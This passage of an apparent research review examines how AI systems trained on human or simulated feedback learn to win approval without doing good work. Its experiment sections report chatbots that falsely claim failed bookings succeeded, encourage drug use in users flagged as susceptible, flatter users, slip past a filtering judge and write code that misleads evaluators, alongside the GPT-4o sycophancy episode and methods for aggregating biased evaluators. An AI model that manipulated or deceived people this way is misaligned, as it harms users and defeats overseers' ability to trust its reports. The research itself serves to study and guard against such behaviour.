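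In the installation example, the evaluator's values are still ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and values each at 10, the feedback depends only on the average. Values of 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed would produce the same feedback, and an agent trained on those values would suppress errors. More comparisons of the same logs could not rule out these values.

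In a second example, the ambiguity disappears. The agent installs the programming language Python and then optionally NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so the evaluator cannot tell it from no attempt. A failed one does leave a message, and logs where the agent tries NumPy without Python give the value of a failure. Subtracting that value from the value of a log with Python and a NumPy failure gives the value of Python alone. Suppose the ambiguous log scores 2.5 more than Python alone, and the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of one half. A quiet success must then be worth 5 more than no attempt. This calculation assumes that a failure has the same value wherever it occurs.

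Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where standard training had learned a suboptimal policy. It produced the best policy in three. In one of these, the true return was still ambiguous, and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

Lang and Forré describe both events and beliefs by features, such as whether an answer is correct and how polished it looks, because real evaluators do not form probabilities over every possible sequence of events. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its value to the evaluator, and the feedback is the same sum with the strengths the evaluator believes are present. Feedback determines the true return if every combination of feature strengths that really occurs is a weighted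 sum of combinations the evaluator believes in.

Suppose correctness is worth 5 and each unit of polish is worth 1. An evaluator gives 7 to an answer with two units of polish that they wrongly believe is correct, and 5 to a plain answer they believe is correct. A learner who knows these beliefs can work out both values and conclude that the wrong answer deserved 2. But if the evaluator always infers correctness from polish, and never believes an answer has one without the other, the learner can work out only their combined value, not the value of a polished but wrong answer.

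This result also assumes that the evaluators' beliefs are known. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by requiring only a model that can represent every return and feedback function the true belief model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this is a preliminary proposal that they do not test. Lang and colleagues' earlier analysis also excludes agents that tell evaluators directly how well they did, although a chatbot's account of its own work may be most of what its evaluators see.

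### When the person changes

So far the evaluator has had a fixed idea of what is good, even when the agent could mislead them about what it had done. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes

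T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. The cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

In their main example, an AI system can either expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's original self rates each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose it exposes him at each of ten steps.

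- Judged at each step by Bob as he is at that step, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.
- Judged throughout by the original Bob, it is −1,000.
- Judged throughout by the conspiracy theorist, it is 1,000.

An agent that starts with Bob's original self and maximises the reward he gives at the time will influence him whenever it plans for more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to that of recommender systems that maximise total clicks. They also prove a more general result for cases where an action changes the person's reward function once and irreversibly, with no randomness afterwards. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, influence is optimal for a long enough planning horizon, because even a small gain per step eventually outweighs a one-off loss of reward.

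Shorter horizons remove some of these incentives, but they also hide delayed harm, as in the clickbait example. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts. The third column shows each one applied to Bob, starting from his original state.

| Notion of alignment | Whose standard judges the actions | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
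| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influences him, if it plans beyond two steps | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influences him, even with one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on that course |
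| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system does not alter how they change | Leaves him alone | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Requires the designer to decide who is right |
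| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

ParetoUD (UD for "unambiguous desirability") accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the acceptable policies, it chooses one where switching to any other would raise one version's rating only by lowering another's.

Most of these notions protect the original Bob, but some do so only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, maximising either the initial reward or the myopic reward would mean continuing to expose him to conspiracy theories. Across all their examples, Carroll and colleagues find that each notion either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

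Developers can implicitly choose one of these notions through how they collect feedback. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard training of language models to maximising final reward, because annotators compare answers after reading them. If an answer changes an annotator's views, the annotator judges it by the new views. The comparison is loose, since one answer may not change anyone's lasting preferences, but it shows how training could reward sycophancy even when annotators report their views sincerely.

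### Which version of the person should count?

Most people will side with the original Bob, but the numbers alone don't justify this. Suppose the system offers piano lessons to someone who rates the first lesson at −100, then comes to love playing and rates each later lesson at +100. This case is mathematically the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind one of their examples while keeping its structure.

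People have often learned something by the time they look back on a system's influence, which is a reason to trust their later judgement. But the system may have produced that judgement, in which case their approval is weak evidence that the influence was good. Their judgement beforehand was free of the influence, but they may not have known what it would bring. The judgement they would have reached without the system is not a neutral standard either, because people left to themselves can also adopt views they would be better off without.

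How the change happens seems to matter too. The robot's remark about the guests gives the owner a relevant fact, and the owner can still choose tidying. A false remark about guests could also lead the owner to choose cooking, but the owner would have reason to object to it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues use reward functions that evaluate actions directly and changes in the person only indirectly. They suggest that future models could let people evaluate those changes explicitly. Someone would still have to decide whose evaluation of a change counts, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still dispute which changes of preference are legitimate.

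Avoiding all influence is rarely a practical way to sidestep these questions. Tutors and therapy chatbots exist to change how people think. Even a system with no such purpose may change its users' preferences by being useful, as when a recommendation introduces someone to a new kind of music. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with inaction, but for some systems it is unclear what inaction would be. A news feed has to show its posts in some order, and any order may affect what readers come to want.

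ParetoUD is less strict than a ban because it permits influence that every version of the person welcomes. But it also counts versions that would exist only if the system manipulated the person, so the conspiracy-theorist Bob can veto policies that the original Bob would prefer to inaction. A system that can change people in more ways may therefore have fewer acceptable policies. If inaction is the only one left, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider whether to build the system.

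## What happened when language models were trained on feedback they could influence?

Experiments show that language models can learn through ordinary training to get good feedback without doing good work, even if nobody designs them to look for ways to do so. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with simulated users and from a study in which people judged small models' answers. Companies have also published some evidence from public chatbots, but it is harder to interpret.

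### Simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta. In each round, the chatbot held conversations with simulated users, and another language model rated its messages from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to imitate the first group and avoid the second, then started the next round with the updated model. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

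They did this in four settings, each of which gave the chatbot a way to earn good ratings by behaving badly.

| Setting | Why bad behaviour earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Users wanted support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge, for example by telling a chef with a history of overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit |
| Booking | Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk users out of booking |
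| Advice | Users who took a risky step enjoyed it and rated later messages higher | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the step |
| Politics | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all settings, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The training method only reinforced whichever of the chatbot's randomly varying answers the simulated users liked. This undid much of the chatbot's safety training, even though the method had no special way to search for manipulative strategies.

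The settings involve different kinds of influence. In therapy talk and politics, the users' tastes were fixed and the chatbot only had to discover them, so the feedback was biased but the chatbot didn't cause the bias. In the booking setting, the chatbot changed what users believed had happened, like the agent that hid its error messages. The advice setting was the only one where the chatbot changed the user's situation in a way that affected later ratings. One simulated user, encouraged by the chatbot, skipped a dose of the medicine that protects a transplanted organ, felt wonderful, and happily kept chatting with it.

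The advice setting is therefore the closest to the formal models of changing people, but it is also one of the least realistic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that harmful choices would not normally make users happier, and that real booking tools do not fail every time. In three of the settings, the user was played by the same Llama model that the chatbot started from. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, so the size of the changes is weak evidence about deployed chatbots. The experiment is better evidence about training, because it shows that a chatbot can quickly find a weakness in its feedback.

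### Targeting a susceptible minority

Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, since it is implausible that all users would. The chatbot saw notes that described these susceptible users as easily led by the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly.

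In one test after this training, the researchers gave the chatbot two versions of a restaurant owner who kept losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The notes and the message were the same in both versions, except that his character traits made him independent in one and susceptible in the other. The chatbot offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his anger. It told the susceptible version that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

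An invented example shows why this gets higher ratings. Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and caution 7. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a chatbot that always urges caution gets an average rating of 6.94, one that always encourages gets 2.14, and one that encourages only the susceptible users gets 7.04. Compared with always urging caution, encouraging only susceptible users raises the average by 0.1 points, which a developer could easily overlook, but it raises those users' ratings by 5 points.

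The chatbot must also be able to recognise these users. With the same numbers, encouragement increases its expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a single cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to meet that condition. If half are susceptible, any cue that is more common among them is enough.

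This matters because Williams and colleagues tested subtler cues only in populations where half the users were susceptible. In one test, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users faster than it had when the notes described users' character, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another test, nothing distinguished the users at the start, so the chatbot had to judge from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

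The evidence that models target a very small minority therefore comes from a case with explicit labels. A later version of the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious on this point and adds that targeting depends partly on how easily the model can identify susceptible users. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may get many cues from its users, but they are not labelled as gullible.

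Some of the measured difference between the two groups may also come from how the researchers measured harm. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide which responses were harmful. For milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only when the user was visibly gullible. This cannot easily explain the difference between 75 and 20 percent, because both groups began those conversations in the same way.

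### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training, where it made up as much as three quarters of the data in some runs. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, although it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

Those tests were unreliable anyway. Training on user feedback often barely changed the scores, and the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same as the original model. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Asking the trained chatbot about its principles did not reveal the behaviour either. It said that recommending drug use was never excusable, but when told to write down its reasoning before advising a susceptible user, it mostly argued that the drug would do that user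 good.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was consistently best. In effect, filtering makes the training reward only responses that users like and GPT-4o-mini accepts.

In the booking setting, with the filter in place, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead began to discourage people from booking at all. For example, it warned someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles can be tiring. The judge had access to the failed booking attempt, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many such responses through.

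In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. A better judge might have caught more of the evasive booking responses. The failure in therapy talk and politics would be harder to fix, because each remaining conversation looked acceptable by itself.

### When people judge the answers

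Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators and chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure latent reward directly. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

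The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people who judged answers to this kind of question without a time limit, and the other from the votes of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this substitute and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

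Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs of the models from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, but approval clearly rose. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

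| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points but their approval rate by only 6.0, so they must also have rejected more right answers than before. Training had made wrong answers more convincing and answers in general harder to judge.

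Wen and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, and the share of evaluators who made more errors ranged from 71 percent in the first case to 90 percent in the third. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning as such.

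The trained models misled people in several ways. The question-answering model had invented evidence before training, but afterward its inventions were more plausible and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of these tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's.

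The study is stronger than the simulations because its evaluators were real people paid to be accurate, but weaker because their verdicts played no part in the training. The models learned from a fixed reward and could not influence its source, whereas Williams's chatbot could by steering its users. The habits they learned happened to work on people as well, which is good evidence that a bias in the reward can carry over into persuasion. The study does not show how evaluators would do with more time or how more capable models would behave.

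A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity also failed. It recognises flawed programs almost perfectly when they come from a model that researchers trained to write them on cue, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. A detector that works on deliberately created deception may therefore miss deception that arises as a side effect of training.

### The GPT-4o update

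In April 2025 a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

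OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used its memory of users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

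A calculation with made-up values shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and user ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings have 20 percent of the total weight, the flattering answer ends up 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points behind. At 40 percent, it ends up 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points ahead. The order reverses once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though neither signal has become more biased.

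OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had much the same weakness as the training. If users tend to reward flattery, their ratings will push a model towards it and then make the result look like an improvement. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

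OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try early versions. These measures add evidence that does not depend on whether users liked an answer.

Another of its remedies was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and regret later. But the formal models of influence suggest that an agent that plans over a longer period can also gain more by changing what satisfies people.

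### How far were user ratings to blame?

OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the experiments, but it is far from proven. OpenAI's two accounts include no comparison between versions of the model trained with and without the new signal. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so the recovery does not show which of them mattered. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

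Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were not new to OpenAI's training either; the company's first account describes them as part of how it normally teaches its models. Ratings alone are therefore not enough to produce an obviously sycophantic model. How the developer uses them, including how heavily it weights them against other rewards, probably matters a great deal.

The episode is also only weak evidence that the model influenced its evaluators. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it trained on ratings of the new version. A fixed preference for agreeable answers among evaluators could explain everything that happened. The episode does show that a large developer with several layers of testing could release a model with this fault.

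### Training on real users' reactions

A study from Meta isolates the effect of user feedback better, because it compares models that differ only in how much weight the feedback had. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive one, and combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and for safety.

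They then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but the weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a heart weight of 0.1 received hearts 9.7 percent more often than the one with no heart reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received them 28 percent more often. If the original rate was close to one in a thousand, the 28 percent increase amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

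Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in Han and colleagues' comparison, although they describe this gain as compatible with maintaining both. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased, while safety fell by a similar amount in both versions. These scores come from reward models, so they do not establish that people got worse help. The most visible change was in tone, which became more cheerful and, in the researchers' word, "bubbly".

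The heart reward also had biases like those in the experiments. It sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal. Removing such examples from the data made little difference, so the researchers left most of them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. People also tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. When the researchers optimised too strongly for the heart reward, the chatbot learned to say goodbye repeatedly, as in "Bye! Sending Love!"

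Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, and the correlation shows only that the model predicted hearts well, not that hearts reflect anything more valuable. Han and colleagues found that a 10-point higher share of hearts on someone's first day went with 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people may return to a chatbot because it is charming as well as because it is useful, and this finding does not show that the hearts made them return.

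Real user feedback has therefore confirmed part of the earlier work. Training on it raises approval, some of that approval comes at the expense of other goals, and a second reward can limit the damage only if it has enough weight. The evidence for the more alarming results, such as lying about bookings and singling out susceptible users, still comes only from simulations. Similar drift may also arise without user ratings. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) find that when a model's own outputs supply the comparisons, training can reinforce a slant that happens to accompany its better answers.

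All of these experiments used models released in 2023 or 2024, so they poorly indicate how sycophantic current chatbots are. Feedback also does not always shift models' behavior in the same direction, and Yang and colleagues found mixed results for open models. But the incentive to influence feedback does not depend on a model's age, and Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

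If a deployed chatbot targeted a small group, the averages that companies publish would probably not reveal it. Williams and colleagues point out that a test may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour unless it resembles the conversations used in training. Usually only the developers have those conversations.

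## Can truth discovery find the right answer when evaluators are biased?

Wen and colleagues could tell when their evaluators were wrong because they chose tasks with known answers. A developer usually has only the evaluators' reports, which often conflict. Truth discovery methods use these conflicts to jointly estimate the correct answers and each evaluator's reliability. Unlike an agent that treats feedback as ground truth, such a method can rate an evaluator as usually wrong. But reports alone don't show whether the evaluators as a group are mostly right or mostly wrong.

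### When a majority helps

Suppose five evaluators each say whether a chatbot's answer is correct, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

With 25 such evaluators, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that even a crowd only slightly better than chance will probably reach the correct answer if it is large enough.

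By the same arithmetic, adding evaluators makes the majority less accurate when each evaluator is worse than chance. If each of the five is right only 30 percent of the time, the majority is right 16 percent of the time, and with 25 evaluators the figure drops to 2 percent. If five evaluators who are right 70 percent of the time share every error, their majority is also right 70 percent of the time, no better than one evaluator alone.

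### The Dawid-Skene method

The classic truth discovery method comes from medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's condition differently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the patient's true condition. A simple version for yes-or-no questions works as follows.

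1. Label every question with the majority's answer.
2. Estimate each evaluator's accuracy p as the share of questions on which they match the current labels.
3. Recompute the labels by a weighted vote, giving each evaluator the weight log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

After the first round, each label is a probability, so a doubtful question counts partly as a yes and partly as a no. The full method also replaces each evaluator's single accuracy with a confusion matrix, which can represent someone who approves nearly all correct answers but also many wrong ones.

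The weight in step 3 is the log-odds that the evaluator is right. It is 2.20 for an accuracy of 90 percent and 0.41 for 60 percent. If one 90 percent evaluator says "yes" and five 60 percent evaluators say "no", the total weight is 2.20 for "yes" and 2.03 for "no", so "yes" is slightly more likely, at 54 percent. A sixth 60 percent evaluator saying "no" would make "no" more likely. An evaluator who guesses at random is right 50 percent of the time and has a weight of zero. An accuracy of 30 percent gives a weight of −0.85, so a "yes" from that evaluator counts as evidence for "no".

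These weights help most when a crowd contains a few experts and many guessers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses a crowd where the experts are always right and everyone else tosses a coin. With 100 experts among 10,000 people, a simple majority is wrong about 16 percent of the time, and with ten experts, about 46 percent. Given enough questions, the Dawid-Skene method can find the experts because they agree with each other more often than guessers do. Gao and Zhou prove that its error rate then falls exponentially as the number of experts grows, even if their share of the crowd shrinks.

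### Three evaluators who always say the opposite

Now suppose two of five evaluators are always right, while the other three always report the opposite of the truth. The majority is wrong on every question, so all the labels in step 1 are wrong. In step 2, the three wrong evaluators match these labels every time and get an estimated accuracy of 100 percent, while the two right ones get 0 percent. Step 3 reverses the reports of the two right evaluators, so all five appear to support the wrong answer, and the method stops there.

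Gao and Zhou point out that an estimate of exactly 0 or 1 can never change again, so they keep the estimates slightly away from both. This prevents some errors, but not the error of mistaking the right labels for their opposites. For any set of labels and accuracies, swapping yes and no throughout and replacing every accuracy p by 1 − p gives the observed reports exactly the same probability. "Two evaluators are perfect and three are always wrong" fits the data as well as "three are perfect and two are always wrong", however many questions they answer. The reports show which questions have the same answer, but not whether that answer is yes or no.

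The evaluators' reports alone cannot establish which answers are right. A question with a known answer would be enough to settle this, as would knowing that most of the correct answers are yes. Without such information, the outcome depends on the method's starting point or on an assumption about the evaluators.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes the majority's labels as the more natural and common starting point. Another option is a prior, an assumption about accuracies made before seeing the data. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the user guide for the statistical software Stan, suggests a prior that favours better-than-chance evaluators, with an expected accuracy of 83 percent on yes-or-no questions. Gao and Zhou instead run the method and then swap all the labels if the evaluators' average estimated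 accuracy is 50 percent or lower.

The table compares two of these choices when two evaluators are always right and the accuracy of the other three varies. It assumes that there are many questions, that the correct answer to half of them is yes, and that the evaluators' errors are independent given the correct answer.

| Accuracy of the other three | Majority is right | Average accuracy of all five | Result from a majority start | Result with Gao and Zhou's check |
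|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 58% | All right | All right |
| 20% | 49% | 52% | All wrong | All right |
| 0% | 0% | 40% | All wrong | All wrong |

In the first row, three of the five evaluators are worse than chance, yet the method recovers every answer starting from the majority's labels. It first estimates the accuracy of the two experts at 66 percent and the others at 64 percent. But the experts always agree with each other, and by the fourth round the estimates are 83 and 35 percent. In the second row, the majority is wrong slightly more often than it is right, and the method ends up with every answer reversed. The check then corrects this, because the five evaluators are right 52 percent of the time on average.

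Ghasemi and Crowley write that Dawid-Skene fails under a biased majority because it "assumes the majority is likely correct". That is true of the usual starting point, but nothing in the model itself favours the majority's answer. The model assumes that each evaluator has fixed error rates and that, given the correct answer, the evaluators' reports are independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the key assumption. Dawid-Skene often still fails when most evaluators are strongly biased, as in Ghasemi and Crowley's test with an 80 percent biased majority, because the usual ways of choosing between the two solutions tend to pick the wrong one. But the remedy is different, because a developer whose evaluators are consistently wrong can reverse their reports instead of discarding them, once the developer knows they need reversing.

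### Evaluators who know different subjects

The assumption of fixed error rates can also fail. In another example from Gao and Zhou, half the evaluators are right 80 percent of the time on common questions and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. Suppose there are 100 evaluators and 10,000 questions, of which 100 are rare. Overall, the first group is right 79.7 percent of the time and the second 50.3 percent. The method therefore gives them weights of about 1.37 and 0.01, which means it practically ignores the second group.

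On the rare questions, this leaves the decision to people who are guessing, so the result is little better than a coin toss. A simple majority vote would be right more than 99 percent of the time, because the guesses mostly cancel out. The method's overall accuracy would still be high, since only 1 percent of the questions are rare. A chatbot's evaluators could produce the same pattern if most of them judge everyday requests well and only a few can recognise a dangerous medical error.

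### When evaluators share their errors

Correlated errors cause a different problem. The three contrarians satisfied the independence assumption, because the correct answer fully determined each of their reports. Suppose instead that three of five evaluators copy one source that is right 60 percent of the time, while the other two judge independently and are each right 80 percent of the time.

The copies always form a majority, so the first labels are the source's opinions. The method therefore estimates the copies' accuracy at 100 percent. It estimates the two better evaluators' accuracy at only 56 percent, because that is how often they match the source. Its final labels are right 60 percent of the time. Counting the copies as one evaluator would raise this to 83 percent, because the two better evaluators would decide whenever they agree and the source would only break ties.

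A better starting point does not help here because the wrong solution fits the data better than the right one, whereas swapped labels fit equally well. Three independent evaluators who are each right 60 percent of the time would be unanimous on 28 percent of questions, but the copies are unanimous on all of them. If we assume the copies are independent, the best explanation is that all three are always right or all three are always wrong.

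Language models that judge other models' answers seem to have this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The standard for a correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

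effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge clearly beat the panel.

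Kohli also tried Dawid-Skene and votes weighted by accuracy. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, even when given the correct answers. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people did not choose. But shared difficulty alone explained only a small part of the gap.

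### What modelling the dependence can repair

Researchers who combine conflicting information from websites have long faced this problem, because websites copy from each other. The main idea for detecting copying, from *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), is that shared false values are much stronger evidence of it than shared true ones. Suppose two independent websites are each right 60 percent of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Both will be right on 36 percent of questions but give the same wrong answer on only 1.6 percent. If they share wrong answers far more often than that, one is probably copying from the other. *Data Fusion* (2015) adds that a source is more likely to be the copier if its accuracy on the shared items differs greatly from its accuracy elsewhere.

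Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying when evaluators can only give a thumbs up or thumbs down. With only one possible wrong answer, two independent evaluators who are each right 60 percent of the time make the same error on 16 percent of questions. Finding shared errors also requires knowing which answers are false, which is what these methods are trying to work out. They therefore estimate the truth, the sources' accuracy and the copying in turn, and repeat. If the copied errors look true at the start, the methods can still mistake the copies for accurate sources that agree.

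Errors can also be correlated when no source copies another. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and Dong, 2015) gives the example of programs that make the same mistakes because they use the same rules to extract facts from web pages. Its method models such correlations, as well as negative ones between sources that cover different subjects, and outperformed earlier methods on three real datasets. The method follows a principle stated in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), that agreement among positively correlated sources should not make their claim more credible.

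*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models used as judges. Its model adds a number for each pair of judges that describes how strongly they tend to vote together. If this tendency is the same whatever the correct answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that discount redundant agreement. If the tendency depends on the correct answer, the amount of agreement is also evidence about which answer is correct.

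In the simplest example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, every judge says yes half the time, whatever the truth. When the correct answer is yes, the judges tend to vote as a block, sometimes for yes and sometimes for no, but when it is no, their votes split about evenly. A method that assumes the judges vote independently learns nothing from these votes, while a rule that answers yes whenever the vote is lopsided becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. The researchers also prove that a method assuming independence can keep making errors at a constant rate even with unlimited judges who are each better than chance. Their method did better than the classical ones on three real tasks, judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

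This does not contradict Kohli's negative result, since Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting both ignore dependence between judges. Kohli cites another method that models correlations between judges and reduces aggregation errors by up to 25 percent. But discounting repeated opinions helps only if some evaluators disagree with them. In the copying example, two better evaluators contradicted the copies. If all five had the same preference for agreeable answers, their reports would look like those of an accurate panel, so no model of dependence could distinguish the two.

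### The surprisingly popular answer

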